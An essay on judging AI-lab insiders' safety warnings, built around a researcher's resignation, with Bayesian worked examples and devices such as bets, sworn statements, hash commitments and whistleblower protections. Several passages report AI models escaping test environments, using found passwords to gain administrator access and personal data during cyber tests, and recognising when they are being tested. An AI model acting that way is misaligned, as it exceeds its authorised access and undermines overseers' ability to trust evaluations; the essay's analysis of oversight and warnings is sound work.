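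Justice Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so even his admissions gave away little they could not already prove. The same caution applies to a company that admits a safety failure after a newspaper has reported it. The report has already done most of the damage, so the admission is less costly than it looks.

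### The complaint that Coxon gave no specifics

Many readers wanted evidence they could examine. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini complained that Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders disregarding warning signs. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and said that without proof of specific negligence nobody could correct it. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

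"Vagueposting" is the wrong word for what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, which was clear enough for them to confirm or deny within hours. The word better fits his charge that the companies are irresponsible, since his only example of a bad decision was the race itself. Forlini also says Coxon suggested no new legislation, which is a little harsh, because Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

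Forlini partly defends Coxon for giving few details, which she says may have made it easier for other researchers to say that they are uncomfortable, because they won't feel obliged to prove anything. This is her guess and did not come from Coxon, but it fits his final post, in which he urged researchers at the labs to "take this moment to call for different conditions". Colleagues did speak up within hours, but they gave opinions in his support and did not publish any documents.

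Even if that was his aim, the gap in the evidence remains. A confidentiality agreement can explain why an insider describes no incident, but Coxon's remark to Mills suggests that he had none to describe, at least at Anthropic.

### Putting numbers on a warning and a hint

The next two steps are easier to follow with a claim that is either true or false, so suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has hidden a failed safety test. This figure and those in the calculations below are illustrative.

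An insider then resigns, at considerable cost, and says that the company hid the test. The reader estimates that 2% of insiders in this position would do so if the claim were true, and 0.5% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds before the warning were 1 to 9, so they become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

Now suppose the insider had only posted a hint about "things the public should know". If 60% of insiders would post such a hint when the claim is true and 50% would when it is false, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to about 12%.

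| Starting belief | After the costly warning | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% |

Two reasonable people can therefore read the same resignation letter, agree about how much evidence it provides, and still disagree about whether the company hid the test.

The 0.5% figure is the hardest to estimate, and it helps to break it down by why an insider might make a false accusation. Perhaps 0.1% would be lying, out of spite or for attention, and 0.4% would have honestly misunderstood something. A sacrifice so large that no liar would accept it removes only the 0.1%. If it doesn't deter anyone sincere, the ratio rises from 4 to 5 and the reader's probability from 31% to 36%. A larger sacrifice therefore does little to make a warning more credible when most false warnings are honest mistakes.

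Trying several estimates is also sensible. If the reader thinks false accusations might be as common as 1% or as rare as 0.2%, the probability after the warning could be from 18% to 53%. A reader who would make the same decision at both ends of this range doesn't need a better estimate.

### Where the starting belief comes from

To judge a claim that a company hid a test result, a reader could start from how often companies in other industries have concealed bad results. There is no comparable starting point for a claim about human extinction, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate.

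Gold is right that Hubinger's figure isn't a measurement, but a reader who refuses to use any number still has to decide how seriously to take the risk. By giving a figure, Hubinger makes clear that he considers extinction neither certain nor negligible, which a phrase like "a real danger" would not do. A reader can treat the figure as a report of his opinion. It would be a mistake to adopt his 10% as a starting belief and then raise it because he said 10%, since that counts his opinion twice.

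Learning what the builders believe should also change a reader's mind less than it might seem. Suppose there is a 90% chance that fear of extinction would be common at AI companies if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not, since some of these companies have always attracted worried people. The first probability is 1.5 times the second, so a reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then becomes certain that the builders are afraid, should end up at about 14%.

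### How many mistaken resignations to expect

The rise from 10% to 31% is correct only if the reader had a particular insider in mind beforehand, such as a friend at the company. Most people hear about an insider because that person has just resigned, and they had no reason to think about the thousands who stayed.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming sincerely convinced of a danger that doesn't exist and leaving over it. On average, five people will leave and warn about this danger. If employees decide independently, the chance that nobody leaves for this reason is less than 1%. The news that someone at the company has resigned in protest therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, however much that person gave up.

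The number of resignations can be informative even when knowing that at least one has happened is not. If a real danger would raise each employee's chance of leaving with a warning to 4 in 1,000, there should be about 20 departures. Five would then be evidence against the danger, and about 11 or more would be evidence for it. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or joint warning from leading AI labs since 2023. But nobody knows how often employees would leave with a warning, either with or without a real danger, so nobody can say whether five is more than one would expect from so many employees over three years.

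Several departures from a single team are harder to explain by chance. At the same rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that three or more members of a 50-person safety team would separately make this mistake and leave is about 1 in 50,000. The explanation could still be innocent, such as a bad manager or a mistaken report that they all read, but a reader would have good reason to ask what had happened.

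The public also hears some warnings far more than others. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that the views of AI risk that reached a mass audience were some of the most extreme. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes biological risks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. If five people leave a company with different worries and readers share only the most frightening post, the public will get an exaggerated idea of what departing staff think.

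### Why ten colleagues may count as one

Several warnings together can seem very convincing. If three insiders with no contact between them each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4, the reader could multiply the ratios to get 64, which would raise a starting belief of 10% to about 88%.

Suppose instead that all three are relying on the same internal test, which gives an alarming result 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, a ratio of 4. Repeating the result doesn't make it more accurate, so the combined ratio is at most 4 however many colleagues repeat it, and the probability rises to at most 31%. The other two statements do help to establish that the test gave an alarming result, which matters if the reader doubted the first speaker's honesty.

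Colleagues can share assumptions as well as data. Lambert accepts that Coxon is acting in good faith and that a substantial group of lab employees agree with him. But he finds many of them, particularly at Anthropic, out of touch. He describes a "religious energy" at the labs and argues that anyone living in that environment will get a distorted view of technical progress. His evidence is mostly his own encounters and those of friends outside the two companies, who may have blind spots of their own. He also concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its future capabilities.

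A second speaker adds more evidence if they would have said something different had the first speaker been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and, according to Lichtenberg, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He can't have based this on Anthropic's 2026 models, so a misleading test of those models would not have affected his estimate. But he shares many of the older theoretical arguments with Anthropic's researchers, and if those arguments are wrong, he and the researchers are probably both wrong.

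### What silence is worth

Suppose only 2% of insiders would resign with a warning if a claim were true, and 0.5% would if it were false. One insider's silence then lowers a 10% belief in the claim only to about 9.9%. If insiders risked nothing by speaking, so that 60% would warn if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, the same silence would lower the belief to under 5%.

Employees' silences, like their warnings, are not independent of one another. One contract or one frightening lawyer can keep everyone quiet, as OpenAI's exit agreement may have done before 2024. So multiplying the small effect of one employee's silence by several thousand employees does not show that the company must be safe.

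Coxon claimed that this kind of silence was common, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The response to his posts partly supports him. paddo, following Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they had been hiding because others have made it safer to do so. People who speak up late in a preference cascade add information about what they already thought, unlike later sharers in an information cascade. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of cascade apart, but Hubinger had published on the danger years earlier, so he at least didn't get his opinion from Coxon.

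Silence is stronger evidence when speaking up would have carried little risk. Any senior researcher at Anthropic could have posted that Coxon was misrepresenting his colleagues, and the company would very likely not have punished them for it. Five days later, paddo found that nobody senior had said Coxon was wrong. This is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' views fairly, but it has almost no bearing on whether those views are correct.

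### Looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker

OpenAI and Anthropic had provided some evidence before Coxon resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that during the summer, about a week apart, they announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The announcements embarrassed the companies, and their value as evidence doesn't depend on Coxon's post. They show that leading developers sometimes fail to contain their models, but not that such a failure could kill everyone.

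Coxon mentioned the attack on Hugging Face in his thread. A reader who had already become more worried when OpenAI disclosed the attack should not become more worried again because Coxon mentioned it. His thread added the opinion of someone who had worked at both companies.

Some of what he told Mills is easier to test than his main warning. He said it was "just a daily fact" that models know when researchers are testing them and think about it. Outside researchers can look for this in public models, and if they find it, they no longer need to take his word for it. Similarly, an auditor with access to the company's records could check a claim about hidden misconduct.

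A warning can justify a check without convincing anyone that it is true. Suppose a regulator can inspect a company's test records for $1 million, and finding a concealed failure early would prevent $5 million of harm. After the vague hint, the probability of a concealed failure is 12%, so an inspection would prevent an average of $600,000 of harm, which is less than it costs. After the costly warning, the probability is 31%, and an inspection would prevent an average of about $1.5 million. The regulator should then send inspectors, even though they will probably find nothing.

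## Making a warning costly on purpose

An insider with a true warning can plan in advance what to put at risk by giving it. The best choice is a penalty that the insider would suffer mainly if the warning were false.

Suppose an insider is 95% sure that managers hid a failed safety test and wants to back the accusation with $500,000. Giving up shares worth that much costs $500,000 whether or not the accusation is true. Promising to pay $500,000 if an independent audit finds the accusation false has an expected cost of only $25,000. A colleague who invented the story, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being true, would lose $500,000 by giving up shares and expect to lose $450,000 by making the promise. The promise therefore deters the liar almost as well as giving up shares does, and its expected cost to the honest insider is a twentieth as much.

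It does so only if someone carries out the audit:

expected penalty = chance of a check × chance that the check finds the claim false × amount at stake

If the chance of an audit is only 10%, the liar's expected loss falls to $45,000. So the insider's first job is usually to rewrite the warning so that an auditor can check it. For example, the insider could replace "the company is reckless", which an auditor can't use, with "on 3 March managers approved the launch although the model had failed its containment test". An auditor who reads that knows which records to request.

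| Device | Cost if the warning is true | Extra cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up or donating shares | The value of the shares | None |
| Signing by name | Career damage | Lost reputation, if someone exposes the error |
| Sworn testimony or a report to officials | Legal fees and possible retaliation | Possible prison, but only for a knowing falsehood |
| A dated, specific prediction | Very little | Lost reputation on a known date |
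| A bet or deposit | Money tied up until the decision | The stake |
| A fingerprint of a hidden claim | Almost nothing | Nothing until the author reveals the claim |
| A joint pledge | A small risk of punishment | Lost reputation, shared with colleagues |

### Shares and signatures

An insider who gives up shares is more convincing if they do so before speaking and publish the size of the grant, the date and the value of any shares they kept, preferably with an accountant's confirmation. Otherwise readers have to guess, as they do with Coxon. Because the cost is sunk, giving up shares suits insiders whose motives are in doubt, such as those accused of talking up the share price, rather than those whom readers consider honest but mistaken. The insider may, however, need the money for lawyers.

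Donating shares is a weaker signal than forfeiting them, because a tax deduction may return about a third of their value and the donor chooses who benefits. If the charity then employs the donor, the sacrifice may be very small.

Signing a warning by name lets readers check where the insider worked and how his or her earlier predictions turned out, and it lets colleagues contradict the statement. The insider should also say which parts he or she saw in person and which came from others. A signature adds little if the employer approves of the message or nobody could check the claim.

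### Statements under oath

In the United States, lying under oath about something important is a crime, and so is lying to a federal agency, even without an oath. Either can bring up to five years in prison. An honest insider mainly risks legal fees and retaliation, which whistleblower laws partly limit.

The insider should start with a lawyer, who can help separate what the insider saw from what they concluded. The insider can then write the facts as numbered statements and give them to an agency with power to investigate, or offer them to a congressional committee as testimony. The insider can also tell the public that the report exists. Readers can examine public testimony, but they usually have only the insider's word that a confidential report exists, because agencies seldom confirm receiving one. A letter from the lawyer would help support the insider's claim.

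An oath adds almost nothing to a forecast, because convicting someone of perjury for swearing that AI could kill everyone by 2030 would require proving that they didn't believe it. Careful wording can also defeat an oath. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, without mentioning that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. An oath therefore supports an accusation only if the sworn statement actually makes the accusation, rather than hinting at it. Readers can ignore the words "under penalty of perjury" at the foot of a blog post, which probably have no legal effect.

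### Dated predictions

A useful prediction names an event, a date, a probability and a source that will settle whether the event happened. For example, an insider might write that there is a 70% chance that a named company will report another escape from a test environment by 30 June 2027. This takes almost no effort to write, and everyone can see whether the prediction came true.

A single prediction made at 70% confidence can't prove much, because predictions at that confidence should fail three times in ten. A list is a better test. If someone makes ten separate predictions at 70% and only two come true, the chance of doing that badly through bad luck is about 0.2%. Readers should check that the list isn't full of predictions anyone could get right without inside knowledge.

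A warning can also make the insider look wrong by succeeding. If an insider predicts that a model will escape its test environment and the company responds by fixing the environment, the escape doesn't happen. The insider can avoid looking wrong by stating the condition in advance, for example by predicting an escape unless the company cuts the test machines off from the internet.

### Bets and deposits

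A bet turns a prediction into a financial risk. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a record of terms that five people agreed in August on the platform X, is a good model for wording one. Three of them, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a second sceptic. The three win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The terms name the official data series, exclude rebounds after a recession, give a rule for close results and send disputes to a neutral arbiter. They also require the population figure to count only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

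The odds determine what such a bet reveals. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%, so MacAskill's stake suggests he put the chance of explosive growth above 20%. He may still have thought it unlikely. An insider who wants to show at least 80% confidence has to stake $4 to win $1.

The five bettors hold no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations. An insider whom readers don't know should deposit the stake with a third party, such as a law firm, with written instructions about who decides, on what evidence and by when. The insider also has to allow for the arbiter's mistakes. If the arbiter gets one case in ten wrong, the honest insider's expected loss on the $500,000 promise rises from $25,000 to $70,000 and the liar's falls from $450,000 to $410,000, so the liar still expects to lose nearly six times as much.

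Deposits fail most easily when the company refuses access to its records. If the insider then gets the money back, a liar who expects a refusal risks very little. If the insider loses it, the company can punish a true accusation by refusing. A regulator or court that can compel access solves this problem, so a deposit works best alongside an official complaint. An insider should also ask a lawyer before betting on anything connected with a publicly traded employer, because using confidential information to make money can be illegal.

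### A bet on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on a bet after humans go extinct, so the person betting against extinction has to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could cause extinction. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans failed to align has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface that day.

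Without interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and has to pay $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance that the world ends. He breaks even when 200 × (1 − p) = 100, so p is 50%. But $100 in 2017 was worth more than $100 in 2030, because he could have invested it. If investments earn a rate r above inflation for T years, the break-even probability becomes:

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

In 2026 Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colburn, who has also warned about AI. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). In the table, the first bet counts as 13 years and the second as four, although the second is slightly shorter than four years.

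| Interest above inflation | Break-even, 2017 bet | Break-even, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Money earning 5.5% interest doubles in 13 years anyway, so Caplan described the first bet as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level.

Even these break-even figures probably exaggerate what the bet shows about Yudkowsky's beliefs. In a comment below the post by Caplan (2017), the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. Caplan's terms cost him $71 more if the world survives and save him nothing if it ends, so the bet is a poor way to raise money however likely he thinks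 the end is. But the extra $71 is a conditional cost, because he pays it only if the world survives.

The bet is also tiny, and another commenter mocked the idea that such trivial sums could show sincerity. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going.

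Colburn's terms are more informative. He is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation, which few people with savings would do unless they doubted they would have to repay. But $250 is still a small price for the publicity.

Caplan argues that people who really expected extinction would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who spends those years trying to prevent extinction may not want much money to spend, and lenders want security. If Colburn had to lock up $500 to guarantee repayment, he would have less to spend before 2030 than if he had never made the bet. People who tried to arrange much larger bets like this have struggled to guarantee repayment.

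An insider who wants to bet a meaningful sum should probably choose an earlier event that people would survive, such as another escape from a test environment, so that the bet can be settled. Losing it would show that the insider had misjudged something relevant, though not that extinction is impossible.

### A claim that stays hidden until later

An insider who can't publish a fact yet can still prove that they knew it on a certain date. They write the claim in a file and run it through a cryptographic hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. The insider publishes the fingerprint today and the file later. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and check that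 it produces the published fingerprint.

The file should also contain a long string of random characters. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the claim was "the model scored X%" could produce a fingerprint for every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

An insider gives up almost nothing by publishing the fingerprint, so it is only a hint until the insider reveals the file. It becomes valuable if other evidence confirms the claim. Suppose the file describes a failed test, and a year later the company admits to it. Once the insider reveals the file, readers know that the insider had the facts before they were public, and they have more reason to trust the next warning.

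Someone could cheat by publishing many fingerprints and revealing only the file whose prediction came true. With ten fingerprints for ten different launch months, a person with no inside knowledge could appear to have known the month in advance. The insider should therefore post fingerprints from one account, number them and promise to reveal every file by a fixed date. Readers should treat a missing file as a failed prediction. Confidentiality agreements still apply when the insider publishes the file, and waiting is a bad idea if people could come to harm in the meantime.

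### A pledge that waits for colleagues

Employees who are afraid to speak alone can agree to speak together. An organiser writes a statement, sets a minimum number of signatories and a deadline, and asks someone outside the company, such as a lawyer, to collect the names. That person publishes the statement with all the names if enough people sign by the deadline, and destroys the list if not.

Suppose managers would fire at most five critics, because losing more would hold up important work. If five people sign, each will probably be fired, but if 200 sign, each faces a 2.5% risk. The lower risk makes each signature weaker evidence of conviction. But unlike with an ordinary open letter, nobody sees who else has signed, so people can't follow the crowd, and the final number is a better measure of what they thought separately.

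Readers can check that the signatories work where they claim to, but not whether the organiser weakened the wording to reach the minimum. A signatory who expects the pledge to fall short of the minimum risks only a leak. A high minimum makes this worse and may leave a true warning unpublished. The organiser could therefore set two levels, publishing only the number of signatories once 50 people have signed and their names once 200 have.

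### Four kinds of cost for companies

Companies can use costly signals too, usually to make promises about their own conduct believable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, described four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The four correspond to the two Fearon identified and the two Quek added.

| Kind | When the company pays | Example | How an insincere company could cheat |
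|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | Promising to test every model before release | Word the promise vaguely |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Building a testing centre | Build something it needed anyway |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Letting outsiders verify its systems year after year | Stop when attention has moved on |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Designing models that people can interpret more easily | Choose a design that will soon pay for itself |

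Anthropic held back its first Claude model until a rival had released a comparable product. *Decoding Intentions* treated this decision as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up sales and attention for as long as it waited. Outsiders could see that it had waited, but not how much of the delay was due to caution.

CSET also points out that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A regulator may see a late launch as caution when the model simply wasn't ready.

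### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described several of Anthropic's recent actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in the laws he was proposing. One was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei says the company used the time to improve security and alignment, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He calls a delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

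The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of 2 to 3 days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities, based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, so the company lost much less than six weeks of progress.

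The delay's strength as a signal depends on how much Anthropic lost by it, which we can't determine from the two figures. A company could lose six weeks of sales from a better model even if its research lost only three days. But a rival can't gain much of an advantage in three days, so the competitive sacrifice was probably modest. A company that was only mildly worried, or that wanted support for its proposed laws, might also have accepted it.

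Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, which would add roughly $130 billion to the company's value. The price had been volatile, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

Two other measures may cost Anthropic more. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety-related projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, which is an installment cost. Lifland estimates that such a wait, applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about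 four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. However, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and can drop it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the pretraining delay changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. That is plausible, but a statement from the outside evaluators who now work at Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees would be better evidence. Anthropic could also name the security and alignment tests it must pass before training begins. If it then failed one and waited until March, the delay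 would be much harder to dismiss.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that it doesn't always, and that sometimes it has little choice. Readers therefore still need to check the company's latest sacrifice, even if it has a general reputation for making them.

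### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a much longer set of warnings in its share prospectus. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

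A company's warning to investors about extinction is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, though it may look like a costly admission. American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out. They have little to sue over if the company lists a danger that never occurs, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. A company that thought extinction very unlikely might therefore include the same warning.

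The law doesn't fully explain the length of Anthropic's risk section, though. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. Under the same rules, SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%. Anthropic evidently either chose to say more than it had to or had more to disclose. But Ortutay also notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, so a long list of dangers is partly marketing.

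The specific incidents are more informative because investors could sue over a false account of them, and investigators could compare the account with the logs. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Shareholders can also sue a company for describing a problem as merely possible after it has happened, as a federal appeals court let them do in 2021 over a security flaw at Google's parent company.

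An insider writing a warning should follow the approach of the incident report and leave out the long list of things that might go wrong.

### When the listener is a rival

The people who most need to believe a warning may work for a competitor, and they have particular reason to distrust it, because a company gains ground if it persuades its rivals to slow down and doesn't slow down itself. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, analyses two AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab must decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

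In the model, fear of losing their place in the race may lead both labs to set their threshold for acting so high that even strong evidence produces no joint action. A lab can also destroy trust in everything it shares by sharing only its most alarming evidence to make the danger look more severe. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. An insider or company should therefore publish the reassuring results along with the frightening ones and describe the test well enough for others to repeat it.

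A believable warning can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others with the same evidence.

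In Ding's numerical example, among labs with such evidence, 18% of advanced labs and 28% of the others publish it, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Public warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. With a higher reward for publishing, 33% of advanced labs and 50% of the others publish, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk rises above what it would be with no warnings.

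Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. With the original reward, about a third of both groups report publicly or privately, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. These figures depend on invented inputs, but the reasoning suggests that an insider whose evidence would reveal a technical lead should take it first to officials or to the people who can fix the problem.

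Ding also finds that when a lab's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always lower the risk, because the lab wouldn't otherwise accept the drawbacks of publishing. Rewards, publicity and legal safe harbours remove that guarantee, because the lab may then publish for other reasons.

### Does protection make whistleblowers less believable?

Laws that protect individual employees create a similar dilemma. If a company can't fire an insider for giving a warning, giving it is no longer a sacrifice, and readers lose one reason to believe it. But without protection, many people with true warnings will keep quiet.

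The usual remedy is a law that protects people who reasonably believe what they report, punishes those who knowingly lie, and gives investigators access to the company's records and systems. The figures below are invented and based on a large workforce in which 50 people know about a real problem, 30 honestly misunderstand something, and 100 would lie if lying were safe.

| Rule | True reports | Honest mistakes | Lies | Share that are true |
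|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 6 | 2 | 56% |
| Protection for everyone who reports | 40 | 24 | 40 | 38% |
| Protection for reasonable belief, punishment for lies | 40 | 20 | 10 | 57% |
| The same, counting only reports that investigators confirm | 36 | 2 | 1 | 92% |

Protecting everyone who reports brings out four times as many true reports but makes the average report less reliable, much as in the laboratory experiment where protection depended only on stated belief. Punishing lies restores the average reliability without losing the true reports, because the penalty falls only on people who lie instead of on everyone who speaks. But only the investigators can remove most of the honest mistakes.

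Punishing deliberately false warnings has weaknesses. Prosecutors have to prove that someone knew a statement was false, which is hard, so some liars will take the risk. Honest employees may also fear that a court will disbelieve them, or decide years later that their belief was unreasonable. If that fear kept half of the 40 truthful reporters quiet, the punishment would do more harm than good. The law should therefore require strong proof of a deliberate lie and not punish mistakes.

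Access may be the hardest part to provide. An investigator needs the legal power to enter the company, the skill to repeat a test on an advanced model, and records that nobody has altered. Ding suggests that an oversight body hold confidential logs of every required evaluation, which would let investigators compare an employee's account with what the company recorded at the time. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside every leading lab would also help, as long as the labs can't dismiss them for finding something embarrassing.

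An insider protected by law can still choose to risk a penalty for a false accusation by repeating it under oath or backing it with a deposit. Someone telling the truth risks little by doing this once investigators have access to the evidence. It adds much less credibility to forecasts of extinction, because no investigator can confirm them.
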